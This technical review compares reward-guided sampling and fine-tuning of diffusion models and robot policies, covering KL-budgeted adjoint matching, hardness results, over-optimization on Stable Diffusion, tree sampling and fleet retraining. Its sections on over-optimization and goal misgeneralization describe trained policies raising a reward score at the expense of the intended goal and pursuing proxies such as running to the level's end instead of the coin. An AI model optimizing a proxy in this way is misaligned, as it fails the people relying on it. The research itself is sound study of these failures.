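The exponential in the tilt magnifies errors in the reward. If every reward is within ε of its true value, the relative odds of two samples can be wrong by a factor of up to e^(2λε). In the three-plan example, if the reward network rates plan B at 3 instead of 2 and plan C at 4 instead of 5, the odds of C over B are too low by a factor of e^(2λ).

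| | Plan B, correct rewards | Plan C, correct rewards | Plan B, with the errors | Plan C, with the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ=1 | 22% | 49% | 56% | 17% |
| λ=2 | 2% | 97% | 54% | 44% |

At λ=1, the odds of C over B are wrong by a factor of 7, and at λ=2 by a factor of 55. Exact guidance would give the same wrong odds, because the error is in the target.

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee et al., 2026) identifies this as QAM's main weakness. A robot's critic makes it worse, because the policy tends to choose actions that the critic overrates, and the critic is then trained on its own predictions for those actions. On one task from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation problems, QAM's training loss rose above 10²⁰ and its success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero.

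Their successor, TRQAM, limits how far the policy can move from the base model. At each training step it estimates the KL divergence D between the two samplers' paths and updates the weight κ of the KL penalty:

κ_new = max( 0, κ + η·(D − D_max) )

Here D_max is the chosen budget and η is a small step size. If the policy has moved too far, κ rises and the tilt weakens. The estimate of D needs almost no extra computation, because it is a sum of squared differences between the tuned and base velocities, which the training loss already uses.

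Under a new protocol with separate pretraining, TRQAM succeeded in 68% of OGBench trials, compared with 35% for QAM and 45% for QAM-E. The KL budget also has to be enforced through the control problem. When Dong and colleagues instead added an ordinary KL penalty to QAM's loss, a strong signal from the critic could override the penalty, and the divergence rose well above the budget.

With a budget, the developer no longer chooses λ directly. The same is true of the guided system in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), which picks, for each prompt, the smallest λ that brings the average reward up to a target. The paper shows that the result is the distribution closest to the base model in KL divergence that still meets the target. In the three-plan example, a reward target of 2.87 and a divergence budget of 1.76 both give λ=1, so two such systems would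 have the same optimum. If the rewards then changed but the target and budget did not, the two systems would generally have different values of λ.

Another successor, SQAM, shows that task success depends only loosely on accuracy. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adjoint that QAM carries back through the base model with t times the critic's gradient at the finished action, which avoids a derivative calculation at every denoising step. In the Gaussian example, this shortcut replaces the exact signal, c·t/(t²+(1−t)²), with c·t, and a noiseless sampler trained this way reaches a mean of 0.62c instead of c.

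Yet SQAM succeeded in 75% of OGBench trials, compared with TRQAM's 68%. SQAM also penalizes the critic for rating the policy's own actions above the recorded ones, and on some cube tasks the shortcut worked poorly without this penalty. The result suggests that, in these tasks, errors in the critic limit performance more than errors in reaching the tilt. A developer with an imperfect reward may therefore have little reason to pursue exact equivalence, so two practical systems can behave very differently.

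### Rewards that make the tilt hard to compute

Better algorithms can reduce many of these errors, but for some combinations of reward and base model, no fast algorithm is likely to exist. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies which tilts a program can sample in time polynomial in the number of values in a sample, given the base model's exact scores.

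Linear rewards are easy. For the reward b·x, the tilted score at any point is the base score at a shifted point plus a constant. With the blending rule for the standard flow, the formula is

s*(x,t) = λb/t + s( x + ((1−t)²/t)·λb, t )

Exact guidance then takes one network call per step, the same as ordinary sampling, with no simulated samples at all.

A reward that penalizes a squared sum can be very hard. Suppose the base model produces lists of d values, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let w be a list of d whole numbers. The reward is

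r(x) = −(d+5)·(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)²

This is zero only if the signs in x split the numbers in w into two groups with equal sums. For instance, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 split into 3+2 and 2+1+1+1. Any list of signs that doesn't give an equal split has a reward of −(d+5) or less. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution (with λ=1) therefore puts more than 99% of its probability on lists that achieve it, so one accurate sample would almost certainly solve the puzzle.

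Deciding whether such a split exists is a hard problem called PARTITION. A fast sampler for all these tilts would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. With 30 numbers and only one way to split them, just 2 of about a billion lists work, so best-of-n sampling would typically need hundreds of millions of draws.

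The difficulty comes from the reward and the base model together. The reward −(x−a)² is also a negative square, but its tilt is simple when the base model is normal. The proof also relies on numbers that can grow exponentially large. PARTITION is manageable when the numbers are small, and the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers, although Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely.

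Rewards that grow with the square of a few quantities are tractable, because tilting by such a reward gives a mixture of linear tilts. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends this to any convex (bowl-shaped) reward that depends on only k combinations of the sample's values. Its algorithm covers the reward with up to (1+4LR)^k linear pieces, where L is the reward's steepest slope and R is the size of the region covered. If LR = 2, the limit is 9 pieces for k = 1 and about 3.5 billion for k = 10.

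If the developer uses Wasserstein distance as the penalty instead of KL divergence, rewards with a single smooth peak become easy to handle, because the program can move each base sample to the best compromise between reward and distance. In one example from the second paper, the base distribution has two equal modes at −2 and 2, and the reward peaks at 2. The KL tilt cuts the share of the mode at −2 to 11%, while the Wasserstein version moves that mode to 0 and leaves its share at 50%. The Wasserstein penalty avoids the hard problem by changing the target. In the PARTITION example, it would move the samples to values other than −1 and +1, which no longer describe a split.

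Fine-tuning can't remove the barrier. Training a network and then drawing one sample from it is itself a randomized algorithm. If training were always fast and always reached the target, this algorithm would solve PARTITION quickly. So for some rewards, either training takes impractically long or the tuned model doesn't sample from the target.

For any one list of numbers, a small network could store and output the right signs, but training has to find them first. After that, each later sample takes little compute, whereas a guided system that keeps nothing from earlier runs has to repeat the search each time. This supports the third view's distinction between direct and amortized optimizers, although both face the same worst case when the reward is new.

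### Where each method spends its computation

Geyfman and colleagues' count of network calls shows how much run-time computation amortization can save. Guidance that simulates K finished samples at each of N steps by running the ordinary sampler to the end needs K·N(N−1)/2 extra calls. For 50 steps and K=8, that is 9,800 extra calls, compared with 50 calls for a fine-tuned model. A separate network that jumps to a finished sample in one call reduces the extra calls to about 400.

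If a training run took the equivalent of a billion calls, fine-tuning would use less total compute than the slow form of guidance after about 100,000 samples, and less than the fast form after about 2.5 million. A developer who expects to produce fewer samples, or to change the reward often, has less reason to fine-tune.

Training calls can also take more computation than sampling calls, because adjoint matching calculates derivatives at every step. Pachebat and colleagues note that the reward's gradient takes a lot of memory and computation when the reward is a large network.

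Some methods combine fine-tuning with run-time search. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAV, which searches for high-reward samples, trains the model to reproduce them, and then searches again from the improved model. If every round were exact and gave all denoising steps equal weight, each would apply the full reward tilt again, so m rounds would multiply the base probabilities by exp(m·λ·r). A variant, DAV-KL, limits this accumulation by penalizing departures from the original model.

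### Whether one method over-optimizes more

A model over-optimizes when it raises the reward score at the expense of what the developer wanted. Lee and colleagues compared fine-tuning and run-time guidance methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. The reward was a neural network's rating of each image's beauty. They checked the results with ImageReward, which was not used in training.

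| Method | Beauty score (the reward) | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DRaFT, fine-tuning without a KL penalty | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS, search at run time | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV-KL, fine-tuning | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV, fine-tuning | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with further search at run time | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

How closely a method stays to the base model seems to matter more than whether it uses the reward in training or at run time. DRaFT, which fine-tunes the model, and DAS, which guides it at run time, reached the same beauty score, but only DRaFT lost diversity and fell on the independent check, where its results varied a lot between training runs. DAV-KL is also a fine-tuned model, but it did slightly better than DAS on the check, with a slightly lower beauty score and somewhat less diversity.

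Guidance can miss the target in its own ways. Lee and colleagues write that guided samplers often optimize too little, while *Are we really tilting?* finds that they optimize too much. Both can be right, because a one-sample plug-in pushes too hard within a mode and too weakly between modes, and too little sampling noise weakens its overall effect.

Errors can also compound during QAM training, whereas a guided sampler with a fixed base model and reward makes the same kind of error on every run without carrying it over to the next. When QAM's critic overrates an action, the policy changes, which then changes the critic's training data, so a small error can grow until the policy collapses.

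## What happens when the reward or the world changes after training

All the comparisons so far have been on the tasks that developers built the systems for. The views about agency differ more on what happens when the reward or the world changes later. A system's response depends largely on how much of its objective can still be adjusted at run time.

### Rewards that arrive at run time

Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that fine-tuning can't handle a reward that nobody knows until the model is in use. Their method, DTS, works out the tilt at run time and leaves the base model unchanged.

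DTS stores partly finished samples in a tree. The root branches into starting noises, each later branch is one denoising step, and the leaves are finished samples. Every node holds an estimate of h, the average exponentiated reward. The program grows the tree by repeating four steps:

1. It walks down from the root, choosing among stored branches with probability proportional to their estimates of h.
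2. At a node with room for another branch, it draws a new one from the base model.
3. It runs the base model from there to a finished sample and stores the path.
4. It scores the sample and updates each node on the path, setting its estimate to the average of its branches' estimates.

If two branches have estimates of 1 and 3, their parent's estimate is 2, and the program follows the second branch 75% of the time. Jain and colleagues prove that, for any bounded reward, the samples converge to the tilted distribution as the tree grows. The program chooses among starting noises in the same way, so initial-value bias disappears too.

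The tests reused one base model for several rewards. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, there were ten rewards, each a classifier's log-probability for one class. The tilted distribution is then roughly the distribution of real photographs of that class, so FID, the usual measure of distance from real images, also measures distance from the target. DTS had an FID of 0.195 (lower is better), and the best of four other guidance methods had 0.241. For single handwritten digits, the scores were 0.014 and 0.039. DTS matched the best competing method with as little as a tenth of the computation.

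Drawing samples from a finished tree takes no further network calls, so DTS also amortizes its computation, but only for one reward at a time. An operator with a new reward could rescore the stored samples and recompute the averages, but the tree would hold few samples in regions where the old reward was low. If users draw many more samples than the tree contains, many will be repeats. For a fixed reward, Jain and colleagues suggest addressing this by training a value network, which would make the method less flexible.

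The DTS paper does not compare DTS with a fine-tuned model under a new reward, so its case against fine-tuning rests on argument. That argument clearly holds for a network tuned on a single reward. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, make the same objection to planners that need training for each task. A network that takes the goal as an input is only a partial exception, because its training must have included the requested goal or something very similar, as Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) note in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*.

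The base model also limits how much a new reward can change a guided system's behavior. *DynaGuide* (2025) describes a real robot running a published policy that puts a cup on a saucer and usually picks the nearer, grey cup. With guidance toward a red cup, the robot found it 80% of the time. When the target was a computer mouse, which the policy had never learned to handle, guidance doubled the number of interactions with it, but the robot still chose the cup more often.

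### A new reward with an old model of the world

A reward defines a planner's goal but doesn't describe how a damaged robot moves. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the trajectory model in their planner, D-MPC, into two diffusion models. One proposes sequences of actions, and the other predicts the states that would follow. The planner samples many sequences, scores their predicted outcomes, and carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

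An operator can add a new objective to the score at any time. If the robot's dynamics change, an engineer retrains only the second model, on a small amount of data from exploratory "play". Diffuser uses a single model for states and actions, so an engineer can't update one without the other.

*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) used the same test procedure, with a simulated defect and 100 episodes of play. D-MPC partly recovered after the researchers retrained its dynamics model, but Diffuser got worse after retraining. A planner without a dynamics model scored 75.9 before the defect, 58.6 after it, and 56.0 after retraining. The paper attributes this to the planner forgetting its earlier behaviour instead of adapting.

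More optimization at run time can even hurt performance. One version of the paper's planner, which ranked candidate plans by predicted return, initially did worse under the defect. According to the paper, ranking favored high-return plans more strongly, which amplified the mismatch with the new dynamics. Ngo and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the reward model is biased and a more accurate world model helps the system plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

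For changes in dynamics, this evidence fits the behavioural view, since a guided planner and a tuned one share the same outdated trajectory model.

### A dial for the strength of the reward

A method can also fix what counts as good behaviour during training and leave the strength of guidance towards it adjustable afterwards. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces CFGRL, which does this for robot policies.

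Let π̂(a|s) be the policy that produced the recorded data. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more future reward action a earns than that policy's average from state s. CFGRL aims for the reweighted policy

π_w(a|s) ∝ π̂(a|s) · f(A(s,a))^w

where f is never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. Frans and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least as much as π̂ on average for any w ≥ 0. Giving more weight to better actions can't lower the average in any state, and a policy that chooses at least as well in every state does at least as well overall. If f is the exponential, π_w is the tilted distribution with the advantage as the reward and w as λ.

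In training, CFGRL labels each recorded action as good or not, and hides the label 10% of the time. One network thus learns a velocity for all actions and another for good ones, and the sampler combines them by classifier-free guidance:

v = v_all + w · (v_good − v_all)

At w=0 the robot imitates all the data, at w=1 it imitates the good actions, and a larger w extrapolates beyond them.

For tasks with a goal, the label can be a state that the robot later reached, and f is then proportional to the chance of reaching that state. Suppose the data contain two actions equally often, and one leads to the goal 20% of the time and the other 40%. The ideal reweighted policy picks the better action 50% of the time at w=0, 67% at w=1 and 89% at w=3.

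Frans and colleagues compared a guidance strength of w=3 with w=1, which is ordinary goal-conditioned imitation, on 24 simulated tasks. w=3 did better on 17 tasks, the same on four and worse on three. Many of the differences were small, but success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a one-cube task with camera images as input. Performance generally rose with w, though on some tasks it fell again at high values. CFGRL needs only one training run for all values of w, whereas methods that fix the strength in training need a separate run for each.

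As usual with classifier-free guidance, the guidance weight w is not exactly λ. For example, one version of CFGRL labels an action good if its advantage is zero or more, so f is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. The ideal policy is then the same for every positive w, yet Frans and colleagues found that changing w could still improve performance. Some of the gain must therefore come from extrapolation that the theorem doesn't cover.

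Turning down the strength can weaken an outdated objective but can't replace it. In the three-plan example, after plan C becomes harmful, setting the strength to zero raises the frozen model's average reward from −2.00 to 0.13, compared with 0.85 for guidance with the new reward. No other setting does noticeably better than zero. The goal-reaching version of CFGRL also lets a user choose another goal from the range that the training data cover.

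### Trained policies that pursue the wrong goal

A frozen policy can also fail when the reward stays the same and only the surroundings change. In a standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained policies to play CoinRun, where the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policies still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

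The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the policy keeps its skills but pursues something other than the training reward. In another experiment, they trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun results. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. A policy that always pursues the proxy can then come within 0.01 of the best average score, so training that stops within that margin may leave the proxy in place.

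In grid-world experiments, policies from ordinary training misgeneralized until the two goals called for different behavior in about 10% of levels in two environments, and about 1% in a third. Training that concentrates on levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score was usually more robust. But in the most complex environment, one such method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the shortfall badly.

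Both studies trained their policies with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and neither used diffusion models. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure for any learned system, so a tuned diffusion planner could have it too, but these experiments don't show how often that would happen.

A planner guided by a hand-written reward for touching the coin would score touching it correctly wherever the coin was, but a learned reward might not help. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic from CoinRun training and found that it gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. A planner guided by that critic would probably ignore the coin as well.

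The critic and the policy had also learned different proxies. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases. A planner that maximized the critic's estimate would have stopped in front of the wall. This is good evidence that direct and amortized optimizers fail differently, since one training process produced both networks.

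Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' behavioural test to example paths in a grid world. The test estimated the probability that a path came from an agent at 99.99% for a path to the goal's old location and 7% for a path that got stuck. So on a behavioural account, a frozen policy can remain fully goal-directed after the world changes, even though it heads to the wrong place.

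### Guidance as a source of training data

Some systems use guidance first and then train its results into the weights. Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026), in *ReGuide*, apply this to robot policies that imitate demonstrations. Such a policy makes small errors, which lead to states absent from the demonstrations, where it makes larger ones. ReGuide turns successful recoveries into new training data:

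1. The program divides the demonstrations into phases and picks typical states from each phase as targets.
2. As the robot works, a dynamics model predicts where the actions being denoised would lead. If that state has drifted from the demonstrations but is still close enough for the prediction to be reliable, guidance pushes the actions toward the current phase's targets.
3. The program keeps only the runs that succeed.
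4. It fine-tunes the policy on these runs and the older data, or trains a new policy from scratch, and can then repeat the loop.

Lin and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with 2,500 runs for each success rate.

| Task | Base policy | Guidance only | Two rounds of fine-tuning | Retraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49% | 50% | 62% | 72% |
| Square | 56% | 58% | 71% | 73% |
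| Transport | 47% | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| Tool Hang | 3% | 4% | 24% | 23% |

The best version of ReGuide multiplied the base policy's success rate by 1.3 to 7.7. The largest factor comes from Tool Hang, where the base policy succeeded 3% of the time and the policy with ReGuide still failed three times out of four.

More data alone doesn't explain the gains. Lin and colleagues also retrained policies on either guided runs or the same number of unguided runs. With 15 added runs on Can, the success rate was 68% with guided data and 58% with unguided data. The rates were 71% and 65% with 30 added runs on Square, and 68% and 59% with 10 on Transport. They did not run this comparison on Tool Hang.

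The trained policies did much better than guidance, so they are not amortized copies of the guided sampler. Keeping only successful runs adds a tilt toward success to the one from guidance. ReGuide therefore provides little evidence about whether two matched systems would behave alike.

Lin and colleagues also did not change the task between rounds. A new definition of success would change which runs the program keeps, but the guidance targets would still come from data on the old task, so few runs might succeed at first. The dynamics model also stays the same in every round, so if a motor broke, the guidance would rely on inaccurate predictions. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses a similar loop to add rare behaviours. It repairs promising drafts into successful trajectories, then trains on them together with older data to limit forgetting.

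### Retraining a fleet while it works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, shortened the gap between use and retraining on real robots. Their 16 two-armed robots shared one policy, a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes, and typically took three to five minutes each.

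The robots sent their experience, including failures and occasional corrections by human operators, to a central computer, where a critic learned to predict success. Li and Levine's adjoint-matching method, QAM, tilted the policy toward actions the critic rated highly. The computer sent an updated policy to the robots every 50 training steps. The online phase lasted four hours, for a total of about 60 robot-hours.

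| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger (imitation with online data) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| The new method, recorded data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| The new method, with online training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Grocery scores are success rates, while scores on the long tasks include partial credit for each step. HG-DAgger had the same four hours of online time, so extra experience alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the long tasks, the final policy was about 24 seconds faster on average than plain imitation.

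The KL penalty always measures divergence from the original imitation policy, so successive tilts don't accumulate. The system as a whole supports the view that fine-tuning moves the objective into training. Each copy of the policy is frozen between updates, but the fleet and the central computer together keep responding to success and failure.

Retraining a policy during use can let it adapt in some of the ways a frozen policy can't, but the change takes hours rather than appearing on the next run. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that this delay could shrink. Its method, DSRL, learns which starting noise to give an existing diffusion policy, and it reached near-optimal behaviour with at least five to ten times fewer samples than earlier approaches.

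Wang and colleagues kept the definition of success fixed, so they measured improvement at known tasks rather than adaptation to a new objective. If operators redefined success, the stored episodes would still carry the old labels, and the critic would learn from both definitions until someone relabelled those episodes. A fault in one robot might have little influence on the shared policy, because that robot would supply only a small part of the data.

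### The experiment that would separate the views

These studies differ in their base models, rewards and training data, so they can't isolate the effect of training a reward into the weights. A cleaner experiment would use one trajectory model and one reward, in an environment small enough for researchers to calculate the tilted distribution exactly. They would build a guided planner and a fine-tuned one, adjust both until a classifier could distinguish their plans with only about 50% accuracy, and then make one change at a time.

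- **A new reward.** Theory already predicts that the guided planner will adapt on its next run and the frozen one won't. The open question is how much retraining the tuned planner needs to catch up, and whether the old reward still affects its plans afterwards.
- **A reversed motor, with the same reward.** Both planners have the same outdated dynamics, so they should fail in the same way. If they didn't, fine-tuning would have changed more than the distribution of plans.
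- **An unfamiliar starting position, with the same reward and motor.** The view that amortized systems are a different kind of optimizer predicts that the planners will now come apart. If they stayed matched across many such positions, that view would lose much of its practical importance.

The researchers should also try guiding the tuned planner with the difference between the new reward and the old one, because this correction may fail when samples are limited. Tuning the three-plan model with λ=2 reduces the share of runs that produce plan A or B from 99% to less than 3%. If plan C then became harmful, a sampler that starts from the tuned model would need far more draws to find an acceptable plan than one that starts from the base model.
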